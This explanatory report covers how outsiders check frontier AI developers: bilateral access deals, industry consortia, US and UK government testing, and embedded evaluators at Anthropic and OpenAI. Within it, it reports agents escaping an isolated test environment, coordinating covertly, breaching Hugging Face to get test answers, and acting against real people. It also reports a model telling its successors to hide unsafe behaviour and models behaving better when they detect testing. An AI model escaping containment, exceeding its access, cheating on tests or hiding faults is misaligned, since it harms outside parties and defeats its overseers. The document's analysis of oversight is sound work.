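# External oversight of frontier AI developers: bilateral access agreements and industry verification consortia

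## What outside checks must establish and two ways to organise them

Frontier developers are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They publish safety statements about how much a model could help someone building a biological weapon, how often it exceeds its instructions, and whether the company would notice if it did. External oversight means that people outside the company check such statements. As of late 2026, most external oversight depends on the developer's consent, and it takes two main forms. In a bilateral agreement, one developer gives one outside partner access on terms the two negotiate. In an industry consortium, several developers form a common body that shares information, sets rules for checking its members, or runs the checks itself.

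### Why safety claims are hard to check from outside

Most outside assessments draw on public information and on products open to anyone. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), such material rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, whether its result holds under other conditions, or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result. Longer documents do not solve this. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages of model cards (descriptions of a model and its test results) and risk reports (written arguments, with evidence, about how much danger its models pose). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nonetheless conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) treats this as an admission that a long document can still be incomplete.

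Some of the secrecy is legitimate, because details of training methods would help competitors and details of security would help attackers. Developers also worry that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Evaluators, in turn, need to keep their private test sets secret. If a developer obtains the questions, its next model may be trained on them, and a good score would then mean little. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, therefore treat confidentiality as a problem for both parties.

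One option is to let a third party read the confidential material and publish only a conclusion. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in models that covertly work against their developers, argues for this arrangement. Readers must then trust the third party's competence as well as its honesty, because the evidence needs expert interpretation. A legislator or an insurer with permission to read a training log or a record of a model's internal activity would understand little of it.

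Much of the relevant activity also takes place before the public has a model to test. Developers use new models internally to write code and run experiments, and test some versions without the safeguards they add for customers. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how little information about this reaches outsiders. California's SB 53, the only state law on frontier AI safety in force when the article appeared in July 2026, requires the largest developers to report regularly on the risks of internal use. They file these reports privately with the governor's Office of Emergency Services, and the law sets no minimum for what a report must contain. In the same month, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had ignored instructions to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub,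 a public code-sharing site. According to Transformer, the disclosure came at least ten weeks after the event.

### The Hugging Face incident

A more serious case followed within a day of that disclosure. OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with reduced safeguards and in an environment that was meant to have no route to the internet. The models were working as agents, taking long series of actions without step-by-step instructions. Avcioglu (2026) summarises the company's technical report in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*. The agents got past the isolation, exploited weaknesses in OpenAI's research infrastructure, and turned an internal package-management system (a store of software components) into a message board, where they exchanged technical information and coordinated without human direction.

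Once online, the agents found exposed credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and exploited them along with flaws in its systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset workers, gained full administrative control of at least one production machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face hosted the answers to the test the agents were taking. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, informed Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed the incident publicly the next day.

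OpenAI first handled the Hugging Face incident as a security breach. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company reclassified it as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks. OpenAI calls it the most severe activity of this kind that it has identified from its models, and attributes it mainly to an internal-only research model. Outside researchers later reconstructed part of the incident in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

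### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Until recently, external evaluators usually received the release version of a model (its final checkpoint) shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the break-in happened during development and the model chiefly responsible was not on sale. Evaluators who wait for the release version would test such a model after the damage was done, or never test it at all.

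Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. The July incident, for example, required a network boundary with holes, an internal tool that agents could repurpose as a noticeboard, and monitoring that raised no alarm until six days after the intrusion had ended. An evaluator who only sends prompts to a finished model and reads the replies would see none of these.

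Another difficulty affects both early and late testing. Some models can tell when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave more safely when they do. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model with this ability and a capacity for deception could appear harmless in every evaluation and act differently afterwards. Evaluators would then need more than the model's visible behaviour, such as access to its internal workings.

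The argument about timing is hard to dispute, since it follows from the dates and from OpenAI's own description of the model. Apollo concludes that meaningful testing requires evaluators inside the company with an employee's access, but this claim needs more support. OpenAI's employees already had that access, yet according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the agents had been moving through other systems for two months without anyone realising what they were doing. Access makes discovery possible, but evaluators still have to look in the right place with adequate tools. Apollo also has an interest in the outcome, as it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the argument. Tests of the final version still serve a more limited purpose, because they examine the product that customers will use.

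### Disclosure, evaluation, verification and audit

These four terms often appear as synonyms, though they leave the public with quite different things to take on trust.

Disclosure is publication by the developer. It can be honest and detailed, but the developer decides what goes in.

Researchers typically evaluate an AI system by giving it a series of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Some evaluations measure capabilities such as hacking, and others test for undesirable behaviour or assess the company's safety protocols. Either the developer or an outsider can run them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from evaluations beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluations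 at Stanford University, added that testing many interacting agents instead of a single model introduces more sources of variation in the result.

Verification tests whether the evidence supports a particular claim. If a developer states that its monitoring covers every internal use of its models, a verifier would obtain a list of those uses and check whether any are missing from the monitoring records. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising embedded evaluators' work around safety claims that they try to verify or falsify. This method makes a failed claim easy to recognise, but a developer can avoid failure by claiming little.

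An audit addresses that weakness by also measuring developers against external standards. In the definition that Brundage and colleagues give, outside auditors get extensive but secure access to a developer's confidential information. They use it to check rigorously what the developer claims about safety and security, and to judge how its systems and practices compare with the relevant standards. Their audits would cover the whole organisation, including its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions, and they propose four AI Assurance Levels to express how much confidence a given audit justifies. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require third-party audits from January 2028 of whether developers follow their own safety plans. According to Transformer, the auditors will not have to assess whether the plans are any good, so without an external standard a company could pass by following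 a weak plan.

### Amodei's proposal and the response to it

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 12 September 2026, combined both forms of oversight in one plan. Amodei argued that developers should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to contribute heavily to building their successors, which was accelerating progress, and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Other developers, including Anthropic, had recorded similar though less severe incidents, and Amodei wanted every company to act as if the July break-in had been its own.

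His plan begins with embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing, employee-like access who would verify that a company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as completed models. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, without waiting for competitors. Amodei pointed to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops, and permissions "mostly comparable" to those of internal risk teams. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, some of which would need government support for legal reasons. Beyond that, Amodei wanted democratic governments to seek coordination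 with authoritarian ones.

Other chief executives quickly endorsed the essay, though they did not all endorse the same thing. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* collects their statements. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access, saying "we will do the same". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed towards the right path and connected it with his company's recent call for an industry-wide standards body. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, wrote only "Dario is right" and made no specific commitment. In late September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary White House document. It included a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but the pledge did not specify what the auditor or evaluator would be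 allowed to see.

### How the two models differ and combine

Developers normally embed evaluators through bilateral agreements, which two parties can sign without waiting for the rest of the industry and can adapt to a particular model or risk. However, outsiders have trouble comparing the results, because a favourable report under one set of terms may mean considerably less than a favourable report under another. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually grant non-public access through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. When OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in November 2026, the terms differed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Apollo would work inside the company for four months,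 with OpenAI selecting the staff it could speak to, while Transluce, another evaluator, could use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI had approved in advance.

A consortium can remove that variation by applying the same rules to every member. It also has more reason to invest in methods that work across companies. But its members write their own rules, and a rule that needs everyone's agreement may be no stricter than the most reluctant member will accept. Reaching agreement also takes time.

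The two models can work together, because a consortium can write the rules that bilateral contracts follow. The consortium would set the minimum access, the contents of a report and the permitted grounds for withholding information. A developer and an evaluator would adopt those rules in their contract and negotiate only the details of the job, such as the model and the dates. Parts of such a system exist. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, publishes guidance on third-party assessments, which it regards as a complement to internal safety work. Evaluators can also write common rules. One set, the AEF-1 standard, has had early use in individual evaluations, according to AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning another body, with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier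 AI (SAFA).

Each model also provides something the other lacks. In a passage of the essay quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei expected voluntary standard-setting to "go better with the verifiability provided by permanent embedded evaluators". A company has less reason to accept a burdensome rule if it cannot tell whether its competitors are following it. Apollo argues that developers know their own training runs better than any visitor could, so an outside specialist is most useful when it can spread its research across several companies. That requires outside review to become normal practice instead of a one-off arrangement with a single cooperative developer.

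### Five questions for any arrangement

The value of a bilateral, collective or mixed arrangement depends on the answers to five questions: what does the checker see, what standard do they apply, who may publish the findings, who chooses and pays the checker, and what happens after a bad finding? The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026, signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, offers demanding answers to most of them.

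An evaluator's access can range from a public chat window to source code, training data, internal messages and private conversations with staff. The signatories want evaluators to have access equivalent to that of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties. With less access, a clean report establishes less, because the evaluator cannot rule out a problem in a system that the developer kept closed.

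The standard determines what counts as a problem. It may be the developer's own policy, a legal requirement or industry-wide rules. Without a standard, a finding of "no serious concerns" reflects the evaluator's own judgement, and two evaluators may mean different things by it.

Publication rights determine how much of the result others can see. Developers commonly want a redaction right, which lets them remove specified information from a report before it is published. The letter accepts redaction for a limited time and on listed grounds, including intellectual property, privacy and security. It also matters whether the evaluator may tell readers that something has been removed.

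Selection and payment affect the evaluator's incentives before the work begins. An evaluator that depends on the developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be. The signatories would exclude evaluators that frontier developers own or govern, or that have other significant business with them, and would bar any payment that depends on the findings.

The letter calls for protecting evaluators from retaliation and giving them a direct line to the company's board, but it sets out no consequences for the developer after a bad finding. The company might fix the fault, delay a release, inform a regulator or carry on as before. State law did not fill this gap in July 2026. According to Transformer, even an alarming quarterly report on internal use would not have given California's governor the power to compel a company to do anything.

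## Government testing agreements

The outside partner in a bilateral agreement can also be a government body. In the United States, this is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the United Kingdom, it is the AI Security Institute, a directorate of the science and technology ministry. Both test frontier models before release, and developers take part voluntarily. The work is publicly funded, so the testers do not depend on developers for income. However, governments have their own interests, which have affected who sees the results and, reportedly, which models the testers receive.

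### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration established in 2023. In August 2024 the institute signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to SC Magazine, these provided a framework for access to new models before and after release. The institute would assess the models' capabilities and risks, then advise the companies on making them safer.

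The full text was not public. Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, pointed out that the announcement included no means of enforcement and no consequences for a company that disregarded the results. It also did not define which findings would call for action. Haven expected practical problems too, because the institute needed a secure way to receive models, developers had to fit testing into their release schedules, and leading private-sector researchers could earn nearly $1 million a year. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had already told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement".

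The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation imposed in the name of national security, but the institute's work changed little. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that the centre would still evaluate models and negotiate voluntary agreements with companies.

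On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were working under updated memoranda. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. NIST did not break that total down by developer or indicate how thorough each evaluation was, so the total is a poor guide to how closely CAISI had examined any one company.

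### How a test proceeds

Public documents only partly describe how the testing works. The developer begins by giving CAISI access to a model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. A release version might refuse a question about nerve agents, and the tester would then learn little about what information the model could provide. Testing a version without safeguards lets the tester estimate what someone could obtain by bypassing them or stealing the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reported that Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said the company's collaboration would also assess safeguards, which presumably requires a version with them in place.

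Evaluators then test the model, mainly for risks involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Staff from other agencies may join them, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. NIST does not explain what these environments are for, but they would let evaluators compare a model's answers with secret knowledge of weapons or hacking methods without revealing it to the developer. In March 2026, CAISI also began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on methods for evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to Edwards (2026) in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

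The results serve both the developer and the government. Developers can use them to make what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements", but they are not required to make any. Evaluators from different government agencies give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. CAISI can assess the model again after release.

NIST's announcement does not specify how long evaluators have to test a model, whether they can study its internal workings, or whether they learn what the developer changed in response. It describes access to models but does not mention access to a company's staff, internal messages or monitoring systems. Under such terms, CAISI could have tested OpenAI's models and still missed the weaknesses behind the Hugging Face incident.

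The announcement did not promise publication either. Haven had expected the institute to follow NIST's long tradition of public reporting, and for a time it did. CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that is not party to these agreements. Then, in June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies implemented a new executive order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, attributes this to people familiar with the matter. The same people said officials had also told CAISI to remove the May announcement. CAISI continued testing internally.

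### The classified framework of 2026

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. It created a second route for government testing, in which the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, has the decisive role. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers.

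A developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides after consulting other officials, using a classified threshold. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as critical infrastructure operators, which the developer and the government select together. Confidentiality and intellectual-property terms protect the developer's information. Under the order, none of this can be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or approval before release.

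The White House finalised the framework by the beginning of August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared on 10 September. Neither the government nor a company has to release the results of a review or disclose that one took place. Sam Altman disclosed that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive", but he did not say what the reviewers tested, which standard they used or what they found.

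Secrecy is reasonable here because it keeps the tests out of training data and denies attackers a guide to the most useful models, but it also makes errors harder to detect. The NSA's director both sets the threshold and determines which models meet it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can validate the result. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not rely on developers for funding. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. This would provide a second expert opinion without revealing the tests, though the public would still have to trust people it could not question.

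### Pre-release testing in the United Kingdom

In 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading developers pledged to share models with the UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. By June 2024, according to Haven, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had kept the pledge. OpenAI had shared models after their launch, but it was unclear whether it had shared any beforehand. The models Anthropic shared included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the institute tested before release. The institute passed the results to its US counterpart.

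The AI Security Institute has since signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. Microsoft announced a testing agreement with the institute in May 2026, alongside the company's agreement with CAISI. The institute's role is still advisory. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offers to help companies develop better practices that could later inform formal standards, and states that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements".

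The AI Security Institute's own experience also shows the risks of this work. In August 2026 the institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the agents had been given internet access to mirror the tools a human attacker would have. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, restricted internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designed the tests. It resumed most of its evaluation work around the end of September, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The institute deserves credit for publishing an account of the failure. Still, government expertise did not prevent the kind of accident the institute was set up to study, and developers have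 good reason to ask how a government tester will contain their models.

In September, Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not receive new models from either company, and noted that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told both companies to withhold models until US authorities had judged them secure. The institute said in a published letter that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

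On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would be able to test leading models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal of US policy after talks between the two governments. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the institute was already evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan was confident about access to that generation but cautious about the longer term. He said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

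The episode showed that even a willing developer may withhold a model from the institute if its home government asks it to. A contract between the institute and the developer cannot easily prevent this, and the UK has no major frontier developer of its own.

### What a state partner adds

The best argument for government testing is that governments have relevant expertise and access to classified information. Judging whether a model's instructions for producing a pathogen would work requires expertise in pathogens, and government laboratories and intelligence agencies have some of that expertise. Private evaluators can hire biologists and security specialists, but they cannot grant them access to state secrets. A government body can also test models from several competitors. CAISI had agreements with five developers by May 2026, which put it in a better position to compare models than an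 evaluator embedded in a single company.

A small budget limits this advantage. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. The testing methods are also immature, and clearance does not help with that problem. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, says in the fuller version of that story, La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, that no standard process exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world. An evaluator who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made while booking.

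CAISI also cannot use a testing agreement to stop a release. If it found a severe danger, it could warn the developer and the rest of the government, but the developer could still release the model. Powers to inspect or block models would have to come from legislation.

In practice, developers may not feel free to refuse to cooperate with the government. Senators complained in August that the administration had forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, and that OpenAI had limited public access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with officials. They called the approach "ad hoc and unpredictable", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. These restrictions did not come from CAISI's agreements, but they make cooperation less voluntary, because the administration can exert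 considerable pressure on a company and has published no standard for when it will do so.

### When a government's priorities change

An evaluator's contract partner usually has a fairly stable purpose, but a government's purpose can change with an election or within a single term. An earlier NIST exercise shows how this can affect publication. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems and found 139 new ways to get around their safeguards. The report was never published. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, people familiar with the matter said that NIST withheld it to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee added that releasing such studies had also been very difficult under President Biden.

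CAISI's position became much less secure in 2026. In April the White House pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly over his ties to Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company refused to lower its models' guardrails on autonomous weapons. Anthropic was therefore submitting models to CAISI while fighting the Pentagon in court. In May the White House called off the signing of an executive order nearly identical to June's. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks had lobbied against it overnight. OpenAI, by contrast, lobbied to preserve CAISI and expand its resources.

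By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had no permanent leader. Burns's successor had resigned after a few months, and NIST's head was serving as acting director. The centre was still not publishing its research, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had reported that three senior officials would move to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that proximity to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both outcomes are plausible, but outsiders would struggle to tell which had happened while the centre's results remain unpublished.

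The centre's future role is also unclear, including how it will divide work with the planned industry body SAFA. The voluntary document that developers signed at the White House in September does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A temporary White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days to recommend a federal response to AI risks, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports.

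A statute could give the centre a more durable mandate and require it to publish what it safely can. As of May 2026, lawmakers had drafted bills to establish the centre permanently in law, but Congress had passed none.

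## Contracts that place independent evaluators inside a developer

Embedded evaluators work inside the company that builds a model, whereas government testers receive the model from the company. Two developers announced embedded arrangements in autumn 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The publicly known terms come from these organisations' announcements and from reporting on the negotiations.

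### Negotiations over control of the reports

Amodei promised in September that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, reports that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that reports would reveal trade secrets. By 8 October, according to one person familiar with the talks, Anthropic's discussions with some evaluators appeared to have moved past that demand.

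Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. For firms new to the work, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

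Even with the denial, OpenAI has considerable influence over what evaluators publish. Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the developer's consent. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is confidential, so that clause gives a developer nearly as much control as a right to approve the text.

METR published its own proposal on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to let evaluators be open about redactions and limits on their access.

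### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents deep access for evaluators as a substitute for publishing dangerous or commercially sensitive material. The evaluators see the material, then share evidence and "reasoned conclusions" about the risks.

The company lists four requirements for such work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong. They also need independence, which rules out holding shares in the developer or depending on it financially or operationally. Finally, they need access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish.

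Anthropic does not yet grant that access and freedom to every evaluator. It is developing three tiers, which NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes:

- Tier one is for narrow investigations. Anthropic decides what the evaluator sees and must approve anything it publishes.
- Tier two gives evaluators more information and lets them publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, and they can challenge the redactions publicly.
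- Tier three combines similar publication rights with employee-like access. METR is the only evaluator in it.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in tier one. It published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and wider publication rights when the review ends. According to Clubic, newer partners start with less access while Anthropic checks that they can keep secrets and have the necessary resources and skills.

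This is a sensible precaution, since an organisation that has never handled a frontier developer's training data could leak it by accident. But it also lets the company under review decide when its reviewer has earned the right to publish freely. An evaluator hoping to move up a tier has some reason to avoid annoying Anthropic during the review that will determine whether it does.

### Where Accenture stands

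Accenture, a consulting firm, was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026). This would include red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), assessing whether models act as intended, and testing safeguards. Anthropic wrote that embedded evaluators in general would have access "comparable to an employee's", but that many details were still unsettled.

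In October, Anthropic again named Accenture as an evaluator, but Clubic does not assign the partnership to any of the three tiers. Accenture is not in tier three, which contains only METR. Anthropic also described its other partnerships as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights, and had told Reuters that it reserved approval over reports by new firms. Accenture therefore probably works under conditions close to those of tier one. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly, while METR was to use its own funds, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

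### What METR can see at Anthropic

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. The team can therefore see most things by default, and Anthropic has to justify the exceptions. This lets evaluators follow unexpected leads without first negotiating access. For example, an evaluator who finds an odd log entry can go directly to the engineer who can explain it.

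Anthropic excludes three categories of information: customer data, legally privileged communications and model architecture.

Withholding customer data protects people who never agreed to the evaluation, but it means METR must rely on Anthropic's own account of how models behave when customers use them. Every company is entitled to legal privilege, which covers confidential exchanges with lawyers. Because companies usually bring in lawyers after a serious incident, METR could be unable to read some of the frankest discussion of what went wrong.

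The most contentious exclusion is the model's architecture, meaning the design of its neural network. Anthropic fears leaks because METR's evaluators may also work for other companies. But architecture can matter to safety. For example, a design that let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down would weaken any monitoring that relies on reading that reasoning. Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it, but METR would have to know enough to ask for them.

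The team also works apart from the rest of METR. Its members have signed enforceable agreements, and other METR researchers, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, cannot see their work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents the six evaluators from showing a puzzling result to most of their colleagues.

### METR's right to publish

METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risk levels, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only of information in narrow categories that both parties know in advance. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, provided it does not reveal what Anthropic removed, according to the announcement as quoted by Infobae.

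The right to comment on redactions makes the right to redact harder to abuse. Suppose Anthropic removed a figure for how often a model deceived its users. METR could not print the number, but it could tell readers that a figure was missing, that METR's conclusion depended on it, and that METR saw no good reason for the removal. Anthropic would then have to defend its decision in public, though readers would still have to trust METR about the figure's importance.

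METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after the announcement, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. For that assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a far broader right than the one it announced in October. It is unclear whether the October terms applied. METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

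METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some of the redacted material was hard to describe without revealing it. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A second expert reading would be most useful for such ambiguous evidence, but nobody outside the two organisations could provide one.

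### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI gave each of its four assessors a separate task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what they may receive: model checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation, and discussions with researchers and engineers. Each assessor gets "some of" these, depending on what its evaluation needs.

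**Apollo Research.** Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors aligned and under control. OpenAI has already found similar behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol, which began leaving instructions during training that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

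Apollo will examine four claims from OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026): that training did not give models an incentive to subvert, that strong evaluations do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the other three claims.

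For the work on training incentives, OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones, along with relevant training data, evaluation results and examples of behaviour that its monitors flagged. Apollo can also see results from reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. These results include the rewards and any available reasoning traces. Apollo could therefore check whether a model earned high rewards when its reasoning showed it hiding a mistake, and then test later checkpoints to see whether this behaviour had become more common.

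The access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set evaluation periods, so some of the claims are much easier to refute than to confirm. A single example would disprove the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, but a search of selected models and dates cannot rule out attempts by other models or at other times. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety research group, similarly think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

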